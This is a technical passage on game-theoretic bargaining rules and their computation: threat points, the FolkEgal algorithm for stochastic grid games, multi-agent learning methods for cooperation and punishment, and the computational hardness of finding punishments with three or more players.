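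Here a₁ and a₂ are the players' aspirations, the most each could get from any agreement the other would accept. In the problem with the new option, this gives each player about 76.9, so both benefit from the discovery.

In the example game, the aspirations are 5.5 for Row and 2.75 for Column, which would be gains of 4.5 and 1.75. The rule gives each player the same share of its largest possible gain. That share is 14/23, or about 61%, which puts the target at (3.74, 2.07).

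The rule's weakness is that a player can end up worse off when its partner's aspiration rises. If Row's payoff at DC were 10 instead of 7, every arrangement that was enforceable would remain so, but Row's aspiration would rise from 5.5 to 7. The target would move to (4.2, 1.93), leaving Column worse off, while the Nash and egalitarian targets would not change.

The result also depends on the definition of a best hope. Kıbrıs mentions a variant by Kalai and Rosenthal that uses each player's highest feasible payoff, even if the other player would never accept it. In the example game these payoffs are 7 and 3, and the variant picks exactly CC.

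### The highest total, or one player's best

The utilitarian rule maximises x + y. The highest total over all feasible payoffs is 7, from playing DC forever, but Column would then get 0 and could do better by refusing to cooperate. Among enforceable payoffs, the highest total is 6.5, at (5.5, 1).

The usual defence of the utilitarian rule, associated with the economist John Harsanyi, is that people would choose it before they knew which role they would play. A player with an even chance of being Row or Column would expect 3.25 from the utilitarian target, 3 from CC and 2.4 from the egalitarian target. This argument is persuasive if the players swap roles from one game to the next. But if Column is always Column, it has to cooperate forever for exactly what it could get by refusing.

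Much of the conflict between the rules arises because the players can't pay each other. Nash points out that when bargainers share a common currency and value it in proportion to its amount, his solution gives them equal money profits. If the payoffs in the example game were money, the players could repeat DC and have Row pay Column 3.5 each round. Each would get 3.5, a gain of 2.5. The egalitarian, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules would all choose this arrangement, and no arrangement has a higher total payoff.

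The self-serving rule maximises one player's payoff on the condition that the other gets at least its security value. Kıbrıs calls it dictatorial, but it satisfies scale invariance, contraction independence and strong monotonicity. The main axiom it violates is symmetry. Even an agent that works only for Row has reasons to leave Column more than its security value. Column has an equally good argument for (1, 2.75), and it loses nothing by ending cooperation if it gains nothing from it.

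A finite punishment can deter Column only if Row concedes at least a little. A schedule with 11 rounds of CC and 9 of DC gives payoffs of (5.35, 1.1), so Column gains 0.1 and Row loses 0.15. Row would still need a punishment phase of 19 rounds to stop Column from playing D in a CC round. A later section covers experiments on whether people accept such lopsided offers.

### Payoff units

Suppose a programmer enters Column's payoffs in half-dollars instead of dollars. Column's numbers all double, so the payoffs become (4, 4) for CC, (0, 6) for CD, (7, 0) for DC and (1, 2) for DD. The game itself has not changed, and the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and self-serving schedules stay the same.

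The egalitarian schedule changes. If the players spend a fraction t of the rounds on CC and the rest on CD, their gains are equal when

4t − 1 = (6 − 2t) − 2,

which gives t = 5/6. The players now play CD in one round out of six instead of two out of five. In the original units, Row's payoff rises from 2.4 to 3.33 and Column's falls from 2.4 to 2.17. The utilitarian target also moves, from (5.5, 1) to CC, because CC now has a total of 8 against 7.5.

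The egalitarian and utilitarian rules therefore need payoffs that are comparable between players. Money payoffs may be comparable if a dollar matters about equally to both players, but the rewards of two programs aren't if their designers picked the reward scales independently. The Nash rule doesn't need comparable payoffs. It takes into account how strongly each player prefers one outcome to another, but the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* explains that this doesn't amount to comparing one person's utility with another's.

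Nash's own example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who have nine objects between them, including Jack's knife. In Nash's solution, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Nash describes the utility scales as arbitrary, so these gains don't show that Bill got the better deal. If the numbers were comparable, an egalitarian would let Jack keep the knife with probability 7/8, and both would gain 6.75.

Dependence on units also gives players a reason to misreport their payoffs. Under the egalitarian rule, Column benefits from understating its payoffs: if it reported half of each, the target would move to (1.78, 2.56) in true units. Under the utilitarian rule, it benefits from overstating them, as the move to CC shows. Scale-invariant rules prevent players from gaining by rescaling their payoffs, but not from gaining by every kind of misreporting. Kıbrıs explains that under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky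 rules, a player can gain by pretending to be less afraid of risk.

Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, distinguishes two reasons to compare utilities, to find the highest total and to share it fairly. He accepts an outcome as the value of a game only if some choice of units makes it both efficient and equitable. Tripling Column's payoffs does this for CC. Both players then gain 3, and their total of 10 is higher than at any other enforceable point. In a two-player bargaining problem, the Nash solution is the point that the egalitarian and utilitarian rules both select under such a choice of units.

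### Rewarding the power to harm

The egalitarian, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules measure gains from the disagreement point, so a player who can do more damage gets a better deal. Give Column a third action, H, that pays both players −1 whatever Row does. No sensible schedule would include H. But Column can now hold Row to −1 instead of 1, while Row can still only hold Column to 1. The disagreement point becomes (−1, 1), and all three targets move in Column's favour:

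| Rule | Target without H | Target with H |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (2.4, 2.4) | (0.8, 2.8) |
| Nash | (4, 2) | (3.5, 2.125) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (3.74, 2.07) | (3.03, 2.24) |

Under the egalitarian rule, Row now gets less from cooperating than it could have guaranteed itself before H existed. The utilitarian target stays at (5.5, 1) because that rule uses the security values only to decide which payoffs are enforceable.

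These results exaggerate Column's strength because the security values reflect the harm H does to Row but not the harm it does to Column. Ignoring Column's loss makes sense for a short punishment by a fully patient player. But if cooperation broke down for good and Column played H forever, Column would get −1 as well.

Nash dealt with this in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, a 1950 RAND paper that he published in revised form in 1953. There the players choose their threats:

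1. Each player commits to a strategy that it will carry out if the talks fail.
2. The payoffs from playing these two strategies against each other become the disagreement point.
3. The players receive the Nash solution for that disagreement point.

In Nash's model, each player chooses its threat with the final result in mind. In the original example game, both threaten D, which makes the disagreement point (1, 1) and the Nash solution CC. If Column threatens H instead, the disagreement point becomes (−1, −1), but the solution is still CC because H would hurt both players equally. If H gave Column 1 and Row −1, threatening it would move the target to (3.5, 2.125). A threat helps when carrying it out hurts the player making it little compared with the damage it does to the other player.

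The model requires players who can't back down from their threats. In the seminar with Kuhn, Harsanyi calls such threats irrevocable and defines a cooperative game partly by the players' ability to make them. In a repeated game, the players have to create that commitment themselves, by using punishments that are worth carrying out.

A rule that penalizes players for their threats is still open to the moral objection that a fair division shouldn't depend on who can hurt whom. *On the Moral Objection to Coercion* (White, 2015) begins with Green warning Brown to stay out of Malibu "or you'll be sorry". Brown stays away, so Green never has to do anything, but most people would still think Green had done something wrong unless there was a special justification. Similarly, Column never plays H, but Row gets a lower payoff in every round because Column could. A rule that rewards the threat of H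 also gives every player a reason to look for new ways to do harm.

The best counterargument is that the stronger player has to accept the target. If Column knows that it could extract 2.8, it may refuse 2.4, however fair an outsider would find it. This argument is stronger against a rule meant to predict behaviour than against one meant to guide it.

One way to limit the influence of threats is to change the fallback. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* explores "kinder fallback points" but regards the problem as open. Another way is to let threats restrict which agreements can be chosen without measuring gains from them. Ray and Vohra (2024) do this for groups in which some members can threaten to leave and cooperate among themselves. Their solution treats such a threat as a minimum that the agreement has to respect, but doesn't subtract it from the payoffs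 before multiplying them.

The same idea would work for Row and Column. An agent could use the security values to check which payoffs are enforceable and still measure gains from (1, 1), the payoffs when both play D. The egalitarian target would then stay at (2.4, 2.4) even if Column had H. The difficulty is finding a baseline that both players accept. DD is an obvious candidate here because it is the only equilibrium of the original one-round game, but many games have several equilibria that favour different players.

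### Computing the targets

All five rules are easy to compute once a program has the security values and the corners of the efficient edge. In the example game, those corners are CC and the two self-serving targets.

- **Self-serving:** take the corner at the player's own end of the edge.
- **Utilitarian:** add up the payoffs at each corner and take the highest total. The total changes at a constant rate along a straight segment, so no point between two corners can beat both.
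- **Egalitarian:** move along the edge from Column's end until Row's gain catches up with Column's, and solve one linear equation for the point where they are equal. If Row's gain is larger from the start, or never catches up, take the corner at that end.
- **Kalai–Smorodinsky:** divide each player's gains by its largest possible gain and do the same.
- **Nash:** find the best point on each segment and keep the one with the largest product.

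The Nash rule picks the point where the product of the two players' gains is largest. On a graph of the gains, the product along the line through a segment is largest halfway between the points where the line meets the axes. If that halfway point lies outside the segment, the nearest end of the segment is best. The line through the left segment meets the axes at (0, 1.75) and (7, 0), so its halfway point is (3.5, 0.875), past the segment's right end at CC. The line through the right segment meets them at (0, 3) and (4.5, 0), so its halfway point is (2.25, 1.5), past the segment's left end at CC. CC is therefore the best point on both segments.

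None of this requires anything harder than solving a linear equation, so if the payoffs in the table are fractions, a finite schedule can produce the target exactly. Littman and Stone's threats can then enforce any of these targets that gives both players a strict gain. The method needs a payoff table from which to list the corners. When a single round is a long game with too many strategies to list, a program has to find its target without computing the whole edge.

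## FolkEgal and the egalitarian point in larger games

In the example game, each player makes one choice per round, but rounds in other games can be much longer. Two robots that cross the same warehouse every morning make dozens of moves each time, and each move changes what both can do next. In 2008, Munoz de Cote and Littman published FolkEgal, an algorithm that finds the egalitarian target in two-player games of this kind and enforces it with Littman and Stone's threats.

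### Rounds with many steps

The warehouse is a stochastic game, a model that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. A stochastic game has a set of states, such as the possible positions of the two robots. Here, every round begins in the same state. On each step, both players choose an action simultaneously. The state and the two actions determine each player's payoff for that step and the probability of each possible next state. The round then continues with probability γ and otherwise ends. With γ = 0.95, a round lasts 20 steps on average if nothing else ends it.

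A player's payoff for a round is the sum of its payoffs from the steps. Players care about their average payoff per round, so they do not discount later rounds. Within a round, a distant reward is worth less than an immediate one because the round may end first. A later section covers stochastic games that never restart, with players who discount the future.

Littman and Stone's algorithm needs a payoff table with a row or column for every strategy. In a stochastic game, a strategy must specify an action for every situation that could arise during a round, and since rounds have no maximum length, there are infinitely many strategies. Restricting the players to strategies that never randomise and depend only on the current state doesn't help much. Two players on a three-by-three grid can stand in 72 arrangements. If each player has five possible actions in every arrangement, that leaves 5⁷²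 (about 2 × 10⁵⁰) strategies per player.

### Planning for both players at once

FolkEgal never builds the table. It begins with the security values, which it finds by a method of Shapley's known as value iteration. For player A, the method works as follows:

1. Start with a guess, such as zero, for what each state is worth to A.
2. For each state, write down a small table with an entry for every joint action. The entry is A's immediate payoff plus γ times the guessed worth of the state that follows.
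3. Solve each table as a zero-sum game, and use the result as the new guess for that state.
4. Repeat until the guesses hardly change.

Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.95, 90 passes reduce it to a hundredth of its original size. The last set of tables also gives A's defensive strategy and B's attack strategy. Exact answers can require numbers with unlimited digits, so FolkEgal allows a small error ε and is designed to find an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating.

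The running time is polynomial in 1/(1 − γ), which is the average length of a round, as well as in 1/ε and the largest payoff. This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because the running time can be very long even when γ takes only a few digits to write. If γ is 0.999999, the same hundredfold reduction in error takes about 4.6 million passes. In *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, Hansen and Nie (2025) describe the exact difficulty of solving two-player zero-sum stochastic games as an open problem.

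To find a target, FolkEgal treats the two players as a single planner who controls both. It gives A's payoffs a weight w and B's a weight 1 − w, and looks for the joint plan with the highest weighted total. This is a Markov decision process, a planning problem with only one decision maker, which standard methods solve quickly. Each choice of w yields one point on the outer edge of the feasible payoffs, so the algorithm can examine the edge only where it needs to:

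1. Find the plan that is best for A alone and the plan that is best for B alone. If A's gain is no larger than B's even in A's best plan, that plan is the target, and the same goes for B.
2. Otherwise, choose the weights that give the two plans equal weighted totals, and find the best plan for those weights.
3. If the new plan does no better than the other two, stop. The target lies on the straight line between them.
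4. If it does better, let it replace whichever of the two plans favours the same player, and return to step 2.

The example game is a stochastic game with one state and one step per round. Row's best plan is DC, with payoffs (7, 0), and Column's is CD, with payoffs (0, 3). Weights of 0.3 for Row and 0.7 for Column give both plans a weighted total of 2.1, but CC has a total of 2.6. CC gives Row more than Column, so it replaces DC. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give CC and CD the same total, 2.4, and no joint action has a higher one. The target therefore lies between CC and CD, at (2.4, 2.4).

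### Why the search is short

At every stage, the part of the graph that could still hold a better target is a triangle. The two current plans are the ends of its longest side. The other two sides are limits established by earlier planning, because when a plan is best for some weights, no feasible payoffs lie beyond a certain line through it. In the example game, Row can't get more than 7 and Column can't get more than 3, so the first triangle has corners at (0, 3), (7, 0) and (7, 3), and an area of 10.5.

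When the search finds a new plan, it discards the top of the triangle, because no payoffs lie beyond the line through the new point parallel to the longest side. From the strip below that line, it keeps only a smaller triangle at one end, on the side of the new point where the players' gains are equal. The discarded part of the strip is as tall as this smaller triangle. Its lower edge is the whole longest side of the old triangle, while the smaller triangle's base lies along the top of the strip, where the old triangle is narrower. The search therefore discards at least as much area as it keeps, even without counting the top. In the example game, finding CC reduces the area from 10.5 to about 0.83.

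If the first triangle has area ν₀, the area after T steps is at most ν₀/2ᵀ. A small area also means a small error. The first triangle has a right angle opposite its longest side, and that angle only widens, so the line between the current plans remains the longest side. A triangle can't be taller than its longest side is long, which means that a triangle of area ν has a height of at most √(2ν). If the algorithm stops early and uses the best point on the longest side, the smaller gain is therefore at most √(2ν₀/2ᵀ) below the best possible. To keep this loss within ε, it needs

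T ≥ log₂(2ν₀/ε²).

In the example game, 18 steps are always enough for an error of 0.01. A first triangle of area 10,000 would need 28 steps, and each further decimal place of accuracy adds about seven.

The target's strategies can be easy to compute only because they depend on past play. *Value-Set Iteration* (2025) cites a 2023 proof by Daskalakis and colleagues that in stochastic games it is PPAD-hard to find even a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal coordinates the players, if their actions may depend only on the current state. In FolkEgal, actions also depend on whether anyone has deviated, so the threat of punishment can sustain a plan that neither player would otherwise follow.

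### Five grid games

Munoz de Cote and Littman tested FolkEgal on five small games in which players A and B move around a grid. On each step, a player moves north, south, east or west, or stands still. If both try to enter the same cell, a coin toss decides who gets it. Reaching a goal earns a player 100 and ends the round, so both players get the reward only if they arrive together. Each move subtracts 1 from a player's payoff, or 10 in the asymmetric game, while standing still subtracts nothing. In all five games, γ is 0.95.

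They compared FolkEgal with three other methods. In the defensive method, each player plans for the worst case. In the trusting method, each assumes the other is trying to help it. The third method computes a correlated equilibrium in every state. The table gives the payoffs to A and B.

| Game | Defensive | Trusting | Correlated | FolkEgal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0, 0 | 45.7, 45.7 | 82.8, 82.8 | 82.8, 82.8 |
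| Chicken | 43.7, 43.7 | 42.7, 42.7 | 88.3, 43.7 | 83.6, 83.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 46.5, 46.5 | 46.0, 46.0 | 46.5, 46.5 | 88.8, 88.8 |
| Compromise | 0, 0 | −20, −20 | 68.2, 70.1 | 78.7, 78.7 |
| Asymmetric | 0, 0 | −200, −200 | 32.1, 42.1 | 37.2, 37.2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players can race for a shared goal in the centre or walk to private goals at the sides, which takes one more step. Racing is better for each player whatever the other does, but only one of them can win. Munoz de Cote and Littman expected FolkEgal to send both players to the sides. Instead, it found a plan with slightly less walking, in which one player walks to the centre and waits beside the goal until the other reaches its private goal, so that both score. The players take turns taking the shorter walk.

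In the compromise game, neither player can reach its goal unless the other steps aside. Trusting players push against each other until the round ends, each losing 1 per step for an average of 20 steps. The correlated method produced a plan that Munoz de Cote and Littman had not expected. In it, A stands in B's goal while B walks past to a corner, and B waits there until A has gone back. Each is then three steps from its own goal, and they arrive together. FolkEgal's plan takes five steps in all and gives both players a higher payoff.

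The asymmetric game shows how FolkEgal divides an unequal opportunity. One plan pays (32.13, 42.13). B hangs back one square while A walks left, and both reach goals at the same time. Another pays (85, −10), because B moves out of the way, at a cost of 10, and lets A reach a nearer goal alone. Both security values are 0, so equal gains mean equal payoffs. If t is the share of rounds in which the players use the second plan, then

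32.13 + 52.87t = 42.13 − 52.13t,

which gives t = 2/21, or about 0.1. The players use the first plan in 19 rounds out of 21 and the second in the other two, and each averages 37.2. B gives up about 5 points and A gains about 5, so equality costs almost nothing in total. The Nash rule would pick nearly the same point, (37.4, 36.9).

B will be tempted to stand still when its turn comes to lose 10. Two rounds of punishment are enough to deter this or any other deviation, because no player can get more than 100 in a round, and 100 followed by two zeros averages 33.3.

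In every row, FolkEgal gives the worse-off player at least as much as any other method does, but it is designed to maximise that payoff. Better evidence of its usefulness is that it also has the highest total payoff in four of the games, though only narrowly in the asymmetric one. However, the comparison favours FolkEgal because the other methods solve each round separately and can't use threats that carry over to the next. The correlated method did well despite this disadvantage. It found a Nash equilibrium in all five grids, although it isn't guaranteed to find one and some of the grids were designed to make it fail.

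### When no plan helps both players

If the smaller gain at the target is ε or less, FolkEgal treats the game as a pure contest and returns the two defensive strategies. These strategies may not be an equilibrium when one player is indifferent between its actions, because the program may pick an action that gives the other player a reason to switch (see the section on Littman and Stone's algorithm).

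A rule for breaking ties wouldn't solve this problem, because it can also occur when neither player is indifferent. Suppose B decides whether to open a gate, and gets 1 for opening it and 0 for keeping it shut, whatever A does. A can play safe and get 1, or try the gate and get 5 if it is open and 0 if it is shut. B's security value is 1 and B can never get more, so no plan gives both players a gain. B's only defensive strategy is to open the gate, and A's is to play safe, since B could shut it. FolkEgal therefore returns payoffs of (1, 1), however small ε is, even though A could get 5 by trying the gate.

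The algorithm as printed fails in the gate game, although Munoz de Cote and Littman write that it always finds an approximate equilibrium. Littman and Stone's extra step fixes this by having A switch to its best reply, which changes the payoffs to (5, 1). This step takes little computation even in a stochastic game, because finding a best reply to a fixed strategy is another planning problem with one decision maker.

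### Learning the payoffs during play

FolkEgal requires all the payoffs in advance. If the players must learn them, each also has to guard against the other exploiting the learning period. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, addressed this by treating the choice of a learning algorithm as a move in a game between the agents' designers. In an efficient learning equilibrium, neither designer can gain by switching to another algorithm, whatever the payoffs turn out to be. The algorithms must also reach the payoffs of a one-round equilibrium, and make any deviation unprofitable, within a polynomial number of rounds.

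Their construction starts by having the players try every joint action in the payoff table. In the example game, Row plays C, C, D, D while Column plays C, D, C, D, so after four rounds both have seen every payoff. They then compute an equilibrium and play it. If one player departs from the sequence before it is finished, the other has to punish it without knowing which actions hurt. The punisher assumes that every joint action it has not yet seen gives the deviator nothing, and chooses its punishment on that assumption. Either the assumption is right and the punishment works, or the punisher discovers a new entry in the table, which can happen only a limited number of times because the table is finite.

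In the example game, this leads to DD. Brafman and Tennenholtz also describe a version that aims for the highest total and uses side payments to make it acceptable to both players. In their proof sketch, the player with the larger gain pays half of the total gain to the other player, which can be too little. If the efficient outcome gives the players gains of 4 and −3, the total is 1, and a payment of 0.5 leaves the second player 2.5 below its security value. Paying half the difference between the gains, 3.5 here, always works and leaves both players with the same gain. Brafman and Tennenholtz extend this version to stochastic games, provided the players know roughly how long a plan takes to settle to its long-run average.

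All this requires each player to see the other's payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that without this, an efficient learning equilibrium may not exist. Their proof uses two games that look identical to player 1. The only one-round equilibrium has payoffs of (6, 9) in the first game and (1, 500) in the second. If player 2 behaves in the first game as though it were in the second, it gets 10 instead of 9, while player 1 gets 1 instead of 6 and can't tell that anything is wrong.

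Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2020), in *A Novel Individually Rational Objective In Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, replaced the one-round equilibrium with the egalitarian target and allowed random payoffs, so seeing a joint action once is no longer enough to learn its expected payoffs. If several targets give the same gain to the player who gains less, their definition picks the one that gives the other player the largest gain. In the gate game, this target is (5, 1).

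The UCRG algorithm estimates each joint action's average payoffs with a margin of error that shrinks as the players try it more often. It generally follows the egalitarian schedule for a game with the highest payoffs within those margins. If the actual payoffs are lower, the estimates fall and the schedule changes. The algorithm departs from the schedule to test an uncertain payoff that could change the target.

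Tossou and colleagues measure regret, the total amount by which a player's payoffs fall short of the egalitarian target. When both players use UCRG, each player's regret after T rounds is, with high probability, at most of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. At this rate, playing a thousand times as many rounds reduces the average regret per round only by a factor of ten.

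A single learner can usually achieve a regret of order √T, but two players can't, because a tiny difference in payoffs can move the egalitarian target a long way. Suppose one joint action gives the players (0.5, 1) and all the others give (0.5, 0.5), so the target is (0.5, 1). If one of the others actually gives each player 0.5 + ε, the target moves to (0.5 + ε, 0.5 + ε), and the second player loses almost half its payoff. The players can't safely settle on a schedule until they have made the roughly 1/ε² trials needed to detect a difference of ε.

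The guarantee is also slow to become useful. With four joint actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and 99% confidence, the full formula allows an average shortfall of about 0.47 after 100,000 rounds. It takes about a billion rounds to get this below 0.02. In the two games that Tossou and colleagues simulated, UCRG did better than a simpler method that explores for a set time and then commits. But UCRG pursues the egalitarian target only with a copy of itself. Against any other opponent, it plays for its own security value, so it can't induce a selfish partner to cooperate. Tossou and colleagues leave stochastic games to future work.

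### Learned cooperation and punishment

FolkEgal has to go through every state on every pass, which is impossible in a video game where each screen is a different state. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, kept the cooperative plan and the punishment but had neural networks learn both by trial and error. Their method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, trains two pairs of policies (rules for choosing an action in each state) before play begins. One pair learns to maximise the players' total payoff, while each policy in the other pair learns to maximise its own player's payoff.

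During play, the agent follows its cooperative policy and keeps a running estimate, the debit, of how much its partner has gained by not cooperating. When the debit passes a threshold, the agent switches to its selfish policy until the partner has lost more than it gained, and then cooperates again. The threshold matters because learned policies are imprecise. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested their own adaptation of FolkEgal, an agent that punished any deviation forever. It mistook small errors for deviations and behaved almost like an agent that always defects.

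Defining cooperation as the highest total causes another problem. In the example game, the cooperative policies would learn to play DC forever, which gives Column less than its security value, and no punishment can make Column accept that. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) trains policies for proportional fairness instead. This usually means maximising the sum of the logarithms of the payoffs, or equivalently their product, which selects CC in the example game. The rule resembles the Nash rule but multiplies payoffs rather than gains, so without a further check it doesn't guarantee players their security values either.

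Agents may also keep learning after their designers release them. Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, designed an agent that tests whether its partner's actions look like those of a cooperative learner and punishes the partner for one episode if they don't. It cooperated with copies of itself in the prisoner's dilemma and in the Coin Game, where a player who takes the other's coin gains 1 point and the other loses 2. A partner built to cheat just below what the test could detect ended up cooperating too. The agents could announce that they were punishing, which prevented the endless exchange of punishments that a single misread action can set off under Littman and Stone's strategies. Agents from different designers might not share such a signal, or might misuse it.

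An agent that can influence how its partner learns may use that influence to exploit the partner. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports that agents trained against simpler learners found ways to extort them into unfair cooperation, although such agents could still learn to cooperate fully with one another.

The methods of Lerer and Peysakhovich and of Clifton and Riché use the partner's payoffs in training. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its agent predicts how its partner will respond to each action, then estimates what the result would be worth to itself if the two swapped places. It learns a cooperative policy by adding this estimate to its own expected payoff, and a punishing policy by subtracting it. With equal weights in the example game, Row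 would score CC at 4 + 4 = 8 and DC at 7 + 0 = 7, and so prefer CC. This overestimates Column's payoff at CC, which is only 2, but the error happens to lead to a more acceptable target than the true total would. The method requires both players to have the same actions and to rank the outcomes in the same way.

Morri and colleagues tested the agent against PPO, a standard learning algorithm that defects against copies of itself. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, an agent that always followed its cooperative policy averaged 0.7, while PPO averaged 3.7. When the agent could also switch to punishment, the two players' total rose to 5.99 out of a possible 6, even when both were still learning. In the traveller's dilemma, where each player does best by slightly undercutting the other's number, the total reached 16.8 out of 20, compared with 14 for two PPO agents.

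Punishment helped less in CleanUp-Lite, a grid game in which apples grow only if someone does the unrewarded work of cleaning a river. Two PPO agents earned a total of 14. Replacing one of them with the switching agent raised the total to 16, and replacing it with the purely cooperative agent raised it to 18. This ranking is uncertain because there were only five runs, with margins of up to 5 points. It is plausible, though, because the switching agent punishes its partner by freezing it for five rounds, which also stops the partner from cleaning.

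Results like these depend on the agents' memory and the number of players as well as the learning algorithm. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a policy without memory can sustain only mutual defection, while one bit of memory is enough for cooperation. Comparing an agent that remembers past rounds with one that doesn't may therefore be a poor test of how well either learns. Morri and colleagues limit their method to two players so that the agent knows who defected and can punish only that player.

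## Three or more players: a hardness proof and a cryptographic way round it

In Littman and Stone's threats, one player punishes another. With three or more players, several have to punish a deviator together, and working out how can be much harder.

Suppose two punishers each show heads or tails while a third player, the victim, guesses heads or tails. The victim gets 0 if the coins match and its guess is wrong, and 1 otherwise. The punishers therefore want to match each other without being predictable. If each tosses its own coin, the coins differ half the time and the victim guesses right in half of the remaining rounds, so it averages 3/4. No other odds give the victim a lower average as long as the punishers choose independently. If both punishers could copy a single coin toss that the victim didn't see, they would always match, and the victim would average only 1/2.

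Independent punishers are hard to plan for because their probabilities multiply. If they show heads with probabilities p and q, the victim gets 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) by guessing heads and 1 − pq by guessing tails. The harshest punishment minimizes the larger of these, which is not a linear program because both contain the product pq. Improving the punishment one player at a time doesn't work either. If both punishers always show heads, the victim always wins, and neither punisher can change that alone, because if one switches to tails, the coins differ and the victim wins with either guess.

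### NP-hard and PPAD-hard problems

A problem belongs to the class NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. An example is colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Checking a coloured map is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to find a colouring for every map that has one. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP has a polynomial-time method. It was still open in December 2026, when *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) called it the biggest open problem in mathematics.

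An NP-hard problem doesn't necessarily take exponential time. The conjecture that it does is separate and stronger, and is called the exponential time hypothesis. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each said that one of their AI models had disproved this hypothesis, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

NP-hardness suits questions whose answer may be no, such as whether a map has a three-colouring. A one-round game always has an equilibrium, so finding one belongs to a different class of problems, called PPAD. A typical PPAD problem resembles a maze in which every room has at most two doors. A path that starts in a room with one door has to end somewhere, and it can only end in another room with one door. But the path may pass through an astronomical number of rooms, and nobody knows a general shortcut to the end.

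### Punishment as a colouring problem

Borgs and colleagues prove that computing the disagreement point is NP-hard with three players. They turn the colouring problem into a game. Take a graph, which is a set of n points (nodes) with lines joining some of them. Players 1 and 2 each choose a node and one of three colours for it. Player 3, the victim, names one of the other two players and guesses which node that player chose. The victim gets 1 in any of three cases, and 0 otherwise:

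- Players 1 and 2 chose the same node but different colours.
- They chose neighbouring nodes and the same colour.
- The victim's guess is right.

If the graph has a valid three-colouring, the punishers can each pick a node at random and use its colour from that colouring. Their colours never clash, so the victim can win only by guessing the node, which it does with probability 1/n. The victim can always guarantee this probability by guessing at random, so 1/n is its security value.

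If the graph has no valid three-colouring, the victim can get at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). If one of the punishers picks some node with at least that probability, the victim can guess that node. Otherwise, both punishers spread their choices almost evenly, and each picks every node with probability at least 2/(3n), so any particular pair of nodes comes up with probability at least 4/(9n²). Since no valid colouring exists, the punishers' colours must clash somewhere, and Borgs and colleagues show that clashes occur with a total probability of at least 4/(9n²). A victim that guesses player 2's node at random wins with probability 1/n from the guess alone, and the clashes add at least 1/(3n²) when n is 4 or more.

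Four countries that all border one another, for example, need four colours, and the victim's security value is then at least 13/48, or about 0.271. If two of the countries stop sharing a border, three colours are enough and the value is exactly 0.25. A program that computed security values quickly could therefore be used to solve the colouring problem quickly. So could a program that quickly found the harshest punishment, because working out the victim's best reply to it would give the security value.

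The gap is small. With 100 nodes, the two values are 0.01 and at least 0.010033, so a rough answer might be easier to compute. *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values* (Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, 2008) shows that this helps only if the answer is very rough. For a game of size n, getting the error below any fixed power of 1/n is NP-hard. An error that shrinks like a power of 1/log n is achievable in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

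Hansen and colleagues also find that the difficulty depends on how many actions the victim has. With three players, two actions for the victim and only two possible payoffs, a program can compute the security value exactly in time proportional to the size of the game. With k actions, an accurate approximation takes time of order n to a power proportional to k. They show that this is close to the best possible if a standard assumption about the difficulty of finding cliques (groups of nodes that are all joined to each other) is correct. The usual argument for that assumption relies on the exponential time hypothesis.

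Borgs and colleagues prove that the problem remains NP-hard in three-player games where all the players have the same actions and payoffs. It is also hard in network congestion games, where many players choose routes and slow each other down on shared roads.

### The kibitzer

A group may not need its exact security values, since a weaker punishment is often enough. Borgs and colleagues therefore also prove that finding an equilibrium in a three-player repeated game is at least as hard as finding one in a two-player, one-round game. This result covers every method, including those that never compute a threat.

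The proof adds a kibitzer, a bystander who comments on other people's play. In each round the kibitzer names one player and an action that player could have taken instead. If the suggested action would have given the player more, the player pays the kibitzer the difference, and if it would have given less, the kibitzer pays the player the difference. Everyone else gets 0, and these payments replace the original payoffs.

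The table shows what the kibitzer gets from each suggestion in the example game.

| Row and Column play | Row should play C | Row should play D | Column should play C | Column should play D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| CD | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| DC | −3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| DD | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The kibitzer can profit from every joint action except DD, which is the one-round equilibrium. The proof shows that this holds in general:

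1. The three payoffs add up to zero in every round.
2. Row can guarantee itself at least 0 on average by playing its best reply to Column in the original game, because no suggestion improves on a best reply. Column can do the same. The kibitzer can get 0 by always naming Row and choosing suggestions with the same probabilities that Row uses for its actions.
3. Every player therefore gets exactly 0 in any equilibrium of the repeated game. A player with less would switch to the strategy that guarantees 0, and nobody can get more unless somebody gets less.
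4. Suppose that in some round Row and Column do not play a one-round equilibrium of the original game. One of them then has a better action, and the kibitzer can suggest it and make a profit. Afterwards the kibitzer can copy Row's probabilities forever and average 0. Its discounted payoff is above 0, which contradicts step 3.

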